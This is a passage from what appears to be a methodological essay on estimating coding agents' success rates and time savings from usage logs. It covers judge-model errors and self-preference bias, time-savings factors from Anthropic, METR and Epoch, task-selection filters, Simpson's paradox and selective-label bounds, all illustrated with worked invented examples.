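The raw rate has the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the true rate. The correction fixes the estimate, but its interval is wider than the one from using the 200 labels alone. Lee and colleagues work out how accurate a judge must be for the corrected interval to be the narrower of the two. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between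 pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough.

PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, usually makes better use of the same labels. It starts from the success rate in the hand-labelled sample and adjusts it according to whether the judge passes a larger or smaller share of tasks in the rest of the log than in the sample. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found this method more efficient than Rogan-Gladen for pass-or-fail verdicts. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because prediction-powered inference can be biased when the true success rate differs between the labelled tasks and the scored ones. This could happen if someone used labels from March to correct the results for May. Labelling a fresh random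 sample from each period avoids the problem.

Fresh labels are even more important for comparisons, because the judge may make different errors on different models. For example, if the true success rate is 70% in both periods but a new model writes more persuasive closing messages, the judge's specificity might drop from 0.60 to 0.45. The observed success rate would then rise from 78.5% to 83%. If the analyst corrected both periods with the old error rates, this false gain would grow from 4.5 points to 8.2.

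Fiedler found a real example of a correction reversing the ranking of two models, using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Rogan-Gladen with shared error rates estimated that it was 33 points less accurate, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. Using separate error rates for each model avoided this false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, and no correction could make up for that. Fiedler advises reporting sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when these rates are low or differ between models.

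With 200 fresh labels per period and errors like those in the example, PPI++ would measure the difference between two periods to within about 7 points, which is too imprecise to reliably detect a 3-point gain from an instruction file.

### Judges and their own model family

A judge may favour its own output, which is one reason its errors can differ between models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a unit test. They compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own failures with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. On coding problems, the first rate was about 1.8 times the second for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 times for GPT-5. GPT-5's large ratio comes from a small number of errors, since 97% of its verdicts were right.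 On a test of following simple instructions, most of the twelve judges also favoured their own output, but the bias was statistically clear for only two.

The bias can extend to other models from the same developer. It is hard to tell apart from a fair judgment of quality, because a judge from a strong family has good reason to prefer that family's answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separated the two by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. In all four open-weight families they studied, models received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of their own family than from judges of other families. Qwen and Yi were equally biased on this measure, although a simpler one, which compared how one judge treated different families, made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi almost neutral.

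Hiding model names does little to stop judges from favouring their own output. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that it removed only about 8% of the bias. Awuni and colleagues found that judges tend to favour text they find easy to predict, which would explain why the bias persists when names are hidden. Not every judge has the bias. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found it in five of six judges, with Claude Haiku 4.5 close to neutral, and Pombal and colleagues found that some judges were harsher on their own medical answers.

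Biases this large could account for a typical claimed improvement. If a team switches from one company's model to another's, it should avoid judges from either company. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from several model families reduced the bias but did not remove it. The team can measure the remaining bias by comparing the judges' verdicts with hand labels for each model.

### Tasks with unclear outcomes

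Some outcomes remain unclear because the user changed the goal, the session stopped halfway or the evidence conflicts. Many analysts exclude these tasks. Anthropic excluded the 7.7% of sessions in which its judge found no clear goal, and *AlphaDiana* excluded nine of 60 transcripts with unresolved outcomes. OpenAI has also left uncertain outcomes out of figures about its own agents.

Dropping them is harmless only if the unclear tasks would have succeeded about as often as the rest. They may well have gone worse, since people often abandon work that is going badly. Counting them all as failures avoids flattering the agent, but it penalises the agent for missing evidence. The choice can decide whether there was any improvement at all, as in this invented example with 1,000 tasks in each period:

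| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 600 | 600 |
| Failed | 200 | 100 |
| Unclear | 200 | 300 |
| Success rate without unclear tasks | 75% | 86% |
| Success rate with unclear tasks as failures | 60% | 60% |
| Success rate with unclear tasks as successes | 80% | 90% |

An analyst who drops the unclear tasks will report an 11-point gain, but there may have been no gain if the extra unclear tasks are failures that nobody recorded. The report should therefore give the number of unclear tasks in each period and the success rate both without them and with them counted as failures. The last two rows of the table give the limits on the true success rate, which are 60% to 80% in the first period and 60% to 90% in the second. The analyst can narrow these ranges by asking users what happened in a random sample of unclear tasks from each period.

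## Estimating time saved from transcripts

A success rate gives a five-minute fix the same weight as a week-long project. To find out how much an agent helps, some analysts estimate how much time it saves, usually as a time savings factor:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

If a developer spends one hour directing an agent through work that would have taken her five hours by hand, the time savings factor is 5. The transcript contains evidence about the one hour, but a person or a judge model has to estimate the five hours because nobody observed them.

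Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) introduced the measure in a study of 100,000 conversations with the chatbot Claude. Claude read each conversation and estimated how long a competent professional would need for the same tasks, and how long the user had spent on them. It estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI and that the typical time saving was about 80%, a speedup factor of 5. A saving of *s* corresponds to a speedup factor of 1/(1 − *s*), so increasing the saving from 80% to 90% doubles the factor from 5 to 10.

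Anthropic tested Claude's estimates on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the actual time taken. The developers' own forecasts correlated with the recorded times at 0.67 on a log scale, which counts errors in proportion to task length. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates, based only on each task's title and description, correlated at 0.46. It tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. Anthropic had no similar check on the time users spent, and Claude could not see work they did after the conversation, such as correcting its answers. Randomised trials have mostly found smaller savings, from 56% to a net loss of time.

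The original estimates also did not account for failure. Anthropic added a measure of task success in a later report and, according to the news site The Decoder, then roughly halved its forecast of AI's effect on productivity.

### METR's study of its own staff

In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR applied the ratio to coding agents in *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents*. She used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven technical staff produced in January.

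Deng used timestamps to measure the time people spent with AI. She divided each day into 10-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message. A window with messages in several sessions counted only once. For example, if a developer types messages at 9:02 and 9:31 in one session and at 9:05 in another, two windows are active, so this counts as 20 minutes. Adding up the sessions separately would give 30 minutes.

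This rule can overcount or undercount active time. A message that takes ten seconds to type counts as ten minutes, but the time from 9:10 to 9:30 counts as zero, even if the developer spent it reading the agent's code. If the work would have taken two hours by hand, including those 20 minutes would raise active time from 20 minutes to 40 and lower the factor from 6 to 3. Reading can take a lot of time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. An analyst can check how much the rule matters by recalculating the factor with 5-minute and 30-minute windows.

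GPT-4o shortened each transcript by summarising the agent's actions while keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then judged which requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful output without AI. Deng instructed GPT-5 to give no credit for failed or abandoned work, for setting up the agent, or for fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced.

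Deng compared the judge's estimates with 34 human estimates. Four staff members made estimates for 26 of their own transcripts, and one person estimated another eight from the resulting code changes and issue descriptions. The correlation between the logarithms of the judge's and the human estimates was 0.83, and the judge was typically within a factor of 2 to 3 of the human estimate. This correlation is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.46, because Anthropic used recorded times and Deng had only people's estimates.

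A correlation also ignores scale. If a judge doubled all its estimates, the correlation would stay the same, but everyone's time savings factor would double. In most of the 34 cases, the judge's estimate was higher than the person's. An analyst should therefore compare total hours too. If the judge's total for the labelled tasks is 60 hours and the human total is 40, the factor is probably about 1.5 times too high.

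| Person | Time savings factor | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Average number of main agents running |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.62 | 11.32 | 2.32 |
| B | 6.34 | 4.05 | 1.52 |
| C | 5.08 | 3.87 | 1.40 |
| D | 3.90 | 1.98 | 1.17 |
| E | 3.33 | 2.99 | 1.19 |
| F | 3.15 | 3.19 | 1.26 |
| G | 2.11 | 1.26 | 1.05 |

Including day-to-day uncertainty, the factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. Person A's figures imply that each active day he did work that would have taken roughly 130 hours unassisted. His most extreme transcript had a factor of 196. He had typed two messages asking the agent to evaluate 23 software tools, and the judge estimated that the work would have taken 785 minutes unassisted. For single transcripts, Deng split each window among the sessions active in it, so Person A's time came to about four minutes, less than it would take to read the evaluation with any care.

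Deng calculated a separate factor for each day. Short days can distort an average of such factors, so dividing the total hours' worth of work by the total hours spent gives a better summary of time saved. Suppose someone does 12 hours' worth of work in 6 hours on Monday (a factor of 2) and 10 hours' worth in 1 hour on Tuesday (a factor of 10). The average of the two factors is 6, but the totals are 22 hours' worth of work in 7 hours, which is a factor of 3.1.

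### Why the factor is an upper bound

Deng calls each person's factor a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive AI made them, because most of the known errors push it upwards. For example, the judge tended to assume success when a user left without objecting. It also read each transcript in isolation, so if the programmer with the date bug closes Monday's failed session without comment and gets the fix on Tuesday, the judge may credit the same two hours of work twice. Scoring whole tasks instead of sessions avoids this double counting.

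The judge also estimated times for a generic experienced engineer, while people mostly work on things they specialise in. A migration that would take such an engineer three hours might take a database specialist one. If she finishes it in 30 minutes with an agent, her speedup factor is 2, but the judge's estimate will give 6.

Some of the work would never have happened without AI. For one staff member, this included 3.5 of the 8 code changes in the validation sample, and those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated time. Excluding that work would reduce a time savings factor of 4 to 2.1. This correction is too large if the extra work had any value, so the right figure lies between the two.

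Several staff members also estimated their own speed-up at the end of the day, and all of their estimates were lower than the factor calculated from their transcripts. This is surprising because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's randomised study of early 2025, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points.

Even a correct factor applies only to the hours spent with the agent. Deng gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding at a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings, where AI saves no time. The day's work would have taken 4 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 20 hours without AI, and she did it in 8, so her overall factor is 2.5. In general, if a share *w* of working time has a factor of *F* and the rest has a factor of 1, the overall factor is *wF* + (1 − *w*).

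The factor for coding is only a rough upper bound on the researcher's overall factor, because the transcripts also omit other uses of AI. If she saved even more time with a chatbot, her overall factor could be higher, although Deng thought this unlikely for the staff she studied.

An analyst can apply the corrections one at a time. In this invented example, a developer works an eight-hour day:

| Correction | Hours without AI | Hours spent | Factor |
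|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 4 | 6.0 |
| The judge's estimates are 1.5 times too high | 16 | 4 | 4.0 |
| A tenth of the credited work failed | 14.4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| A third of the remaining work would not have happened without AI | 9.6 | 4 | 2.4 |
| The developer spent another hour reading outside the active windows | 9.6 | 5 | 1.9 |
| AI saved nothing in the other three hours of the day | 12.6 | 8 | 1.6 |

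None of these corrections is extreme, but together they reduce the factor from 6 to 1.6.

### Task substitution

When AI makes some tasks cheap, people do more of them. This makes "how much more productive" ambiguous, and METR (2026), in *Task Substitution and Uplift*, distinguishes three meanings:

- Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster people could do the tasks they did before AI.
- Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer the tasks they do now would take without AI.
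- Uplift in value is how many times more value they produce, if they can choose their tasks freely in both cases.

In METR's example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and code changes. Each document or code change takes her an hour. AI doubles her coding speed, and she still spends half her day on each activity. Her old day of four documents and four code changes would now take six hours, an uplift of 8/6, or 1.33. Her new day produces four documents and eight code changes, which would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 12/8, or 1.5. If the value of her day is the square root of documents times code changes, her uplift in value is √2, or 1.41.

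Under these assumptions, the three measures are the harmonic, geometric and arithmetic means of 1 and the coding speed-up, and they move apart as the speed-up grows:

| Coding speed-up | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 5.50 |

The second row matches Deng's researcher. Her overall uplift on new tasks is a factor of 2.5, but if coding and meetings contribute to value the way code and documents do here, she produces only twice as much value.

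*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves that the gain in value always lies between the other two measures if doubling every task doubles the total value. With AI, the engineer could keep her old mix of tasks and do 1.33 times as much of everything, so her best day is worth at least 1.33 times the old one. Without AI, she could have done the new mix at two-thirds of the scale. She chose a different mix, so her old day was worth at least two-thirds of the new one, and the gain is at most 1.5. The proof assumes that people choose their tasks well and know how much AI speeds up each one. If they don't, the three measures can fall in a different order.

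Transcripts cover only the new tasks that people delegate, so they tend to give the highest figure. The gap is widest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. One of the two economists began building personal apps with Claude Code once it could produce a working one from a single request. Each app would previously have taken him months, so the time savings factor is very large. But he had built almost none before, which suggests that they were never worth much to him. Cunningham and Whitfill show that in such cases, uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by any amount.

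Survey answers fit this pattern. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much they gained from AI, and the median answer was 3x for speed but only 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on how the question was worded. These are self-reports, so the gap between the speed and value answers is more informative than the size of either.

Anthropic's forecast for the whole economy still has this problem, even though it weights tasks by the time people spent on them before AI. METR points out that the forecast's fivefold speed-up comes from requests people chose to bring to Claude. A translator, for example, may give Claude only the paragraphs it handles well, but the calculation applies the speed-up to all of the translator's work.

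Saving one person time can also create extra work for another. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that coding agents made engineers more productive at coding, but the gains did not fully carry through to the firms' output. Reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. The transcripts of the engineer who wrote the code do not include the reviewer's extra hours.

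### Effort in the Codex repository

In 2026 the research group Epoch AI adapted Deng's method to public code. It collected 7,524 merged changes to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three judge models estimate how long one experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. It divided the median estimate evenly among the days when the contributor committed the work, then added up the daily hours for 41 core contributors.

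Epoch had no record of how long the engineers worked, so it could not calculate a time savings factor. Instead, it measured the share of working days on which they completed more work than a person could do unassisted in 24 hours. That share rose from 2.0% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8.2% a year later. The first figure represents only two days out of 101, but the share was still just 1.0% of 578 days in the last quarter of 2025, so the small first sample does not explain the later rise.

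Using merged changes avoids giving credit for work that the team rejected, but the scale of the estimates remains uncertain. The three judges ranked the changes almost identically, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but for the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Deng's validation does not apply to these estimates, because Epoch's judges read code changes instead of transcripts. The dates add another source of error, because an engineer who works all week and commits everything on Friday will seem to have done all the work that day.

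Epoch treats its figures as an upper bound on time saved. The judges estimated how long it would take to reproduce exactly what the engineers merged, but without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

### The case for transcript estimates

Deng argues that her rough estimates can still distinguish between time savings factors of 1, 10 and 100. Even if the judge's estimates were all too high or all too low by up to a factor of 3, person A's true factor would be between about 4 and 35, which rules out factors of 1 and 100. Person G's would be between 0.7 and 6.3, so it would be unclear whether Claude Code saved that person any time.

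Transcripts also capture parallel work, which experiments can miss. Suppose a developer supervises three agents for an hour and each completes a task that would have taken her two hours. She has done six hours of work in one, a speedup factor of 6. Timing each task separately would give a factor of only 2, because each task would count as a full hour. METR's early randomised study had developers work on one issue at a time, and METR (2026) later found its time measurements unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

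Parallel work is already common among the heaviest users. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI had five or more agents running at once at some point during a week in June. Elsewhere, only about a third of users ran two or more. In Deng's data, people had higher time-savings factors when they ran more agents. This doesn't prove that parallel work caused the savings, and the additional tasks may have been less valuable.

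A constant bias also matters less when measuring whether savings are growing. If a judge's estimates are double the true values in both March and May, a rise in the estimated factor from 3 to 4.5 still reflects a true increase of 50%. The comparison requires the same judge, the same window rule and similar tasks in both months. Random assignment can hold the task fixed, as in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which found a 1.8-fold speed-up from using Claude Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6. In a log, the factor can rise just because people become choosier about which tasks they give the agent. A developer who spends two hours a day on tasks with a factor of 6 and two on tasks with a factor of 2 has an average factor of 4. If she goes back to doing the factor-2 tasks by hand, her average rises to 6, although she now gets less done.

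## Which tasks reach the log, and how to correct for it

Task selection affects success rates as well as time savings. People choose which tasks to give an agent, and more tasks drop out before the rest enter a dataset. Each of these filters can raise or lower the success rate even when the agent stays the same.

### Six filters between an idea and a dataset

Suppose a programmer notices that a web page loads slowly. This task reaches a shared dataset only if she thinks the agent could fix it, decides that asking is worth the trouble, and keeps working until there is a result to save. She also has to remain a user and agree to share her sessions, and then a sampling tool has to pick this session. The table follows 1,000 tasks through these steps, using invented numbers. It counts as successes all tasks the agent would complete if someone assigned them.

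| Filter | What drops out | Tasks left | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1,000 | 550 | 55% |
| The user judges the task suitable | Design work and tasks that look too hard | 600 | 420 | 70% |
| The user starts it | Small jobs that are quicker by hand | 500 | 335 | 67% |
| The user does not abandon it | Failed runs with nothing worth saving | 440 | 330 | 75% |
| The person stays a user | Tasks of people who gave up on agents | 400 | 312 | 78% |
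| The user consents to sharing | Private and company code | 100 | 78 | 78% |
| A sampling tool picks it | Repeats of routine requests | 50 | 36 | 72% |

The first filter usually pushes the success rate up. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They tended to delegate work that was boring, self-contained or easy to check, and kept most high-level design for themselves. Outside programming, people also prefer to delegate procedural tasks. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about everyday life and work, 76.8% of answers about scheduling appointments included letting the AI do the task by itself.

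The second filter often lowers the measured success rate, because the tasks people don't bother to delegate tend to be short, and short tasks succeed more often. One Anthropic employee said they probably wouldn't use Claude for anything likely to take under ten minutes. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that success among business users who connect to Claude through their own software fell from around 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more.

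Abandonment raises the rate only if the logging tool discards abandoned work, as *SWE-chat*'s does. Claude Code's session files and *AgentLogs* include failed sessions.

People who get poor results are more likely to stop using an agent, which also raises the success rate. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, or 3 points among conversations about the same kinds of task. Experience may have taught these people to use Claude better, but the sample also lacks everyone who signed up when they did and later left. Suppose half of a team's users succeed 80% of the time and the other half 60%, with equal numbers of tasks. If half of the second group quits, the team's success rate rises from 70% to 73% although nobody's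 results have improved.

Consent can raise or lower the rate. Baumann and colleagues note that, compared with the public projects in their collection, agents might do worse on a company's undocumented old code or better on its well-organised internal libraries. Small collections also depend heavily on who volunteers. For example, *ContextEcho* (2026), a test of how models' behaviour drifts over long sessions, uses 57 sessions from 29 donors.

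Microsoft's service for building test sets from logs applies the last filter by thinning out near-identical prompts. Its "intelligent sampling", which is on by default, doesn't draw sessions at random and also removes messages it classifies as uninformative, such as single characters. Thinning out frequent requests lowers the measured success rate if they are routine tasks the agent handles well, and raises it if they are repeated attempts at something the agent can't do. The resulting test set, which Microsoft calls representative, reflects the range of requests better than their frequency.

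Researchers who build benchmarks from logs filter them further. *RealClawBench* (2026) keeps only sessions with a recoverable intent, a starting state that can be reconstructed, a checkable result and content that is safe to release. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) reduces 5,851 *SWE-chat* sessions to 716, partly by removing those with known misbehaviour. This suits its aim of testing what agents do next from a clean starting point, but a success rate based on those 716 sessions would probably be too high.

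### When the mix of tasks changes

These filters change as agents improve, which can bias before-and-after comparisons that could be valid if the filters stayed the same. Anthropic's engineers described the boundary of what they delegate as a "moving target", and the share of their Claude Code use for new features rose from 14% to 37% in six months.

In this invented example, the agent improves on both easy and hard tasks, but its overall success rate falls:

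| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 72 of 80 (90%) | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| Hard tasks | 6 of 20 (30%) | 27 of 60 (45%) |
| All tasks | 78 of 100 (78%) | 65 of 100 (65%) |

This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) cites the standard example, graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate overall mainly because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Agent logs are messier than the textbook cases because they mix many agents, projects and ways of working, in very unequal amounts.

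The remedy is standardisation, which means calculating both success rates with the same mix of tasks:

standardised rate = share of easy tasks × success rate on easy tasks + share of hard tasks × success rate on hard tasks

With the old mix of 80% easy tasks, the later agent would have scored 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 45% = 85%, 7 points above the earlier agent's 78%. With the new mix of 40% easy tasks, the earlier agent would have scored 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 30% = 54%, 11 points below the later agent's 65%.

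The two gains differ because the agent improved by 5 points on easy tasks and 15 on hard ones, and the new mix gives the hard tasks three times as much weight. Both figures are correct. The 7 points are the improvement on the work people used to delegate, and the 11 points are what they would lose on today's work by going back to the old agent. A team deciding whether to keep the new agent needs the 11-point figure. If the agent had improved equally on easy and hard tasks, both mixes would have given the same gain.

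Standardisation doesn't remove sampling error. With only 100 tasks in each period, the 95% intervals are about ±9 points for the gain of 7 and ±15 for the gain of 11, so neither gain is clearly different from zero. The second interval is wider because it relies heavily on the 20 hard tasks from the first period. With ten times as many tasks, gains of these sizes would both be clearly different from zero.

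Acceptance rates in real data also vary with the kind of task. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,156 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from five agents. Maintainers accepted 82.1% of documentation changes but only 66.1% of new features, possibly because they review documentation less strictly. Devin's acceptance rate rose from about 60% to 80% over 32 weeks, while the share of its work spent on features grew by 9.8 percentage points. Pinna and colleagues suggest that Devin may therefore have improved more than the rise indicates. But at the average acceptance rates in their data, a shift of that size would lower the overall rate by less than 2 points, which is small compared with the rise.

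Splitting the data by one variable may not be enough. In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests with and without a listed co-author, usually a person who had worked on the agent's code. Maintainers merged 53.8% of those with a co-author and 79.8% of those without, which makes human involvement look harmful. But for four of the five agents, pull requests with a co-author had a higher merge rate, by 41.2 percentage points for GitHub's Copilot and 33.5 for Devin. OpenAI's Codex caused the reversal because it produced 64.9% of the pull requests, had a high merge rate and rarely listed a co-author.

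The new result also weakened under further checks. When Yu and colleagues compared pull requests within the same project, Devin's gap shrank to 1.6 points. Copilot's stayed large, but many of its pull requests without a co-author were unfinished drafts with a single commit. Among Copilot pull requests with several commits, the gap was 4.8 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only 38 of these had no co-author, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. Adjusting for the number of commits is also risky because, like session length, it depends on how the work went.

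### Judging difficulty from the request

An analyst who standardises by difficulty has to judge it from the request and the state of the project when the work began. Judging it from the run can turn an improvement into a decline. Suppose people bring 50 easy and 50 hard tasks in each period, and the analyst labels every task with a long session as hard. At first the labels are right, and the agent succeeds on 45 easy tasks and 20 hard ones. A better agent then succeeds on 30 hard tasks and finishes 20 of those so quickly that the analyst labels them easy:

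| | Before | After, with true labels | After, with labels based on session length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 45 of 50 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 65 of 70 (93%) |
| Hard tasks | 20 of 50 (40%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| Rate with equal shares of easy and hard | 65% | 75% | 63% |

The agent improved by 10 points, but standardising with the wrong labels makes this look like a loss of 2. To avoid this, a judge model can rate each request without seeing the rest of the transcript, the date or the agent's name. It should rate requests from both periods in one batch, in random order.

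The opening request can still be misleading. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, analysed 4,782 sessions from users of JetBrains programming tools. A third of the sessions had at least three user messages, and people often switched to another kind of task partway through. Even single messages were difficult to sort into 16 kinds of task, and three models agreed on only 76.1% of the labels. Labelling errors leave some of the change in task mix uncorrected, and so do broad categories, because the "hard" tasks in May may be harder than the "hard" tasks in March.

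### Tasks that nobody delegated

Reweighting can't correct for tasks that people never gave the agent, because the log has no rows for them. If a team never lets its agent work on the payment system, no weighting of the other tasks will show how well the agent would do that work.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a lender, who learns whether someone repays a loan only after granting it. The person choosing may also know things that the data omit, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers this complication in the case of judges. A programmer may do a simple-looking task herself because she remembers that the code is fragile. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence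 of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here even without such hidden knowledge.

An analyst who knows how many tasks people kept can still calculate worst-case bounds. Suppose a team has 100 tasks and delegates 70, of which 56 succeed. The logged success rate is 80%. If the agent would have failed on all 30 of the others, its rate on all 100 tasks would be 56%. If it would have succeeded on all 30, the rate would be 86%. In general:

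lowest possible rate = successes / all tasks

highest possible rate = (successes + tasks not delegated) / all tasks

The gap between the bounds equals the share of tasks that people kept, which is 30% here. A larger log does not narrow the gap if that share stays the same.

If we assume the agent would do no better on the kept tasks than on the delegated ones, the upper bound of the range drops from 86% to 80%. This assumption is plausible for a team that keeps its hardest work, but wrong for one that mostly keeps quick, easy jobs.

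A change in the logged rate may also be a poor guide to the change in the rate on all tasks. If the team delegates 90 of its next 100 tasks and 66 succeed, the logged rate falls from 80% to 73%. The rate on all tasks is now between 66% and 76%, so it could have risen or fallen by as much as 20 points.

Differences in how much colleagues delegate can help narrow the bounds on an agent's success rate. Dizon (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, concludes from an experiment with 73 people that delegation depends more on the person than on the task. Suppose two programmers take tasks in turn from the same queue, so that their tasks are alike on average. One delegates 50 of her 100 tasks and 42 succeed, so the agent's success rate on all 100 would be between 42% and 92%. The other delegates 90 of his 100 and 63 succeed, which gives a range of 63% to 73%. If they are equally good at using the agent,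 the narrower range applies to both, apart from chance variation. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, develop this idea formally, but they think getting a single figure instead of a range requires overly strong assumptions.

### Remedies, from cheapest to most expensive

The easiest remedy is an intake list, which records every task before anyone chooses who will do it. Each line needs a short description and a guess at the difficulty, and someone later adds whether the agent was assigned the task. This takes about a minute per task, or less if the team already has an issue tracker.

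The list gives the number of tasks people kept, which is used to calculate the bounds, and the mix of tasks across all the team's work, which is used for standardisation. Suppose the 70 delegated tasks were 50 easy ones, of which 45 succeeded (90%), and 20 hard ones, of which 11 succeeded (55%). If the list shows that 55 of all 100 tasks were easy and 45 were hard, the standardised success rate is 0.55 × 90% + 0.45 × 55%, or about 74%. This assumes that the agent would do as well on the hard tasks people kept as on the hard tasks they delegated.

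People may also leave tasks off the list. In a METR experiment that began in August 2025, developers listed their tasks before a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one, and 30% to 50% of the developers left some tasks out to avoid doing them without AI. People have less reason to hide tasks from an intake list that doesn't restrict their use of AI, but they will still forget small ones. Transcripts that match no line on the list show how many delegated tasks are missing.

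**A random share of the kept tasks.** The team can also give the agent a random sample of the tasks people would have kept. Suppose it has 1,000 tasks and people keep 300. It draws 30 of those for the agent, which succeeds on 12 (40%). The estimate for all tasks is then 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%, give or take about 6 points, whereas the bounds ran from 56% to 86%. The estimate is also lower than the 74% from the intake list, which suggests that the kept tasks were harder than they were labeled.

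The main drawback is that people spend time on attempts they expect to fail. They may also give up quickly on a task they never wanted to delegate. In METR's experiment, some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. The team should therefore agree in advance on a minimum effort, such as a full request and one round of corrections, and count every task in the draw. It can exclude tasks where a mistake would be dangerous, but then needs to report them separately, with worst-case bounds.

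**Random sampling for review.** Careful review takes the most time, since 200 transcripts at 15 minutes each take 50 hours. The analyst should number all the logged tasks from the period and use a random number generator to choose which to review. This removes only the last filter, the choice of transcripts to review, but it gives an unbiased estimate for the tasks in the log.

The sampling period also affects which tasks appear in a sample. Anthropic's *Learning curves* used one week of conversations from February 2026. Coursework made up 12% of them, down from 19% in November, partly because some students were on winter break. Anthropic (2026) has since begun sampling some conversations every day.

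A random sample can also contain a lot of work from one place. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* selected 716 sessions, and about 31% came from a single project. For variety, the researchers took one session from each project in turn, up to four per project. Sampling this way can change the average success rate. If one project has 90 sessions with an 80% success rate and another has 10 with a 50% rate, 77% of all sessions succeed, but a sample with equal numbers from each project gives 65%. Weighting each project's success rate by its total number of sessions recovers the 77%.

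### Public transcript collections

An analyst without enough logs, or one who wants a baseline, can use the public collections that researchers have released since 2025. Each has passed through its own filters:

| Collection | Size | How sessions got in | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-chat*, from Baumann and colleagues | Almost 18,000 sessions, 707 projects | Developers installed a logging tool and published its logs | Private code, most abandoned work, people who don't try new tools early |
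| SpecStory exports, from Tang and colleagues | 14,789 sessions, 1,441 projects | Researchers searched GitHub for saved chat histories | Private code, people who don't publish their chats |
| *AgentLogs* | 363,624 tasks, 40,565 projects | Researchers downloaded sessions that GitHub shows publicly | Agents on people's own computers, private projects, projects with fewer than 10 stars |
| *TraceLab*, from Zhu and colleagues | 4,265 sessions, 43 developers | Developers provided logs from their own computers | The text of messages and tool results |
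| *ContextEcho* | 57 sessions, 29 donors | Volunteers donated sessions | Short sessions, since the shortest has 28 user messages |

Large collections can still be narrow. *AgentLogs* reports that Copilot ran 98.8% of its recorded jobs, and that only 2.18% of the popular projects it checked had used GitHub's agent service. About 16% of the sessions in *SWE-chat* come from the company that makes the logging tool. The set of contributors also changes. In *AgentLogs*, activity fell from about 3,000 sessions a day in early April 2026 to about 840 by September, and the people who stayed may differ from those who left.

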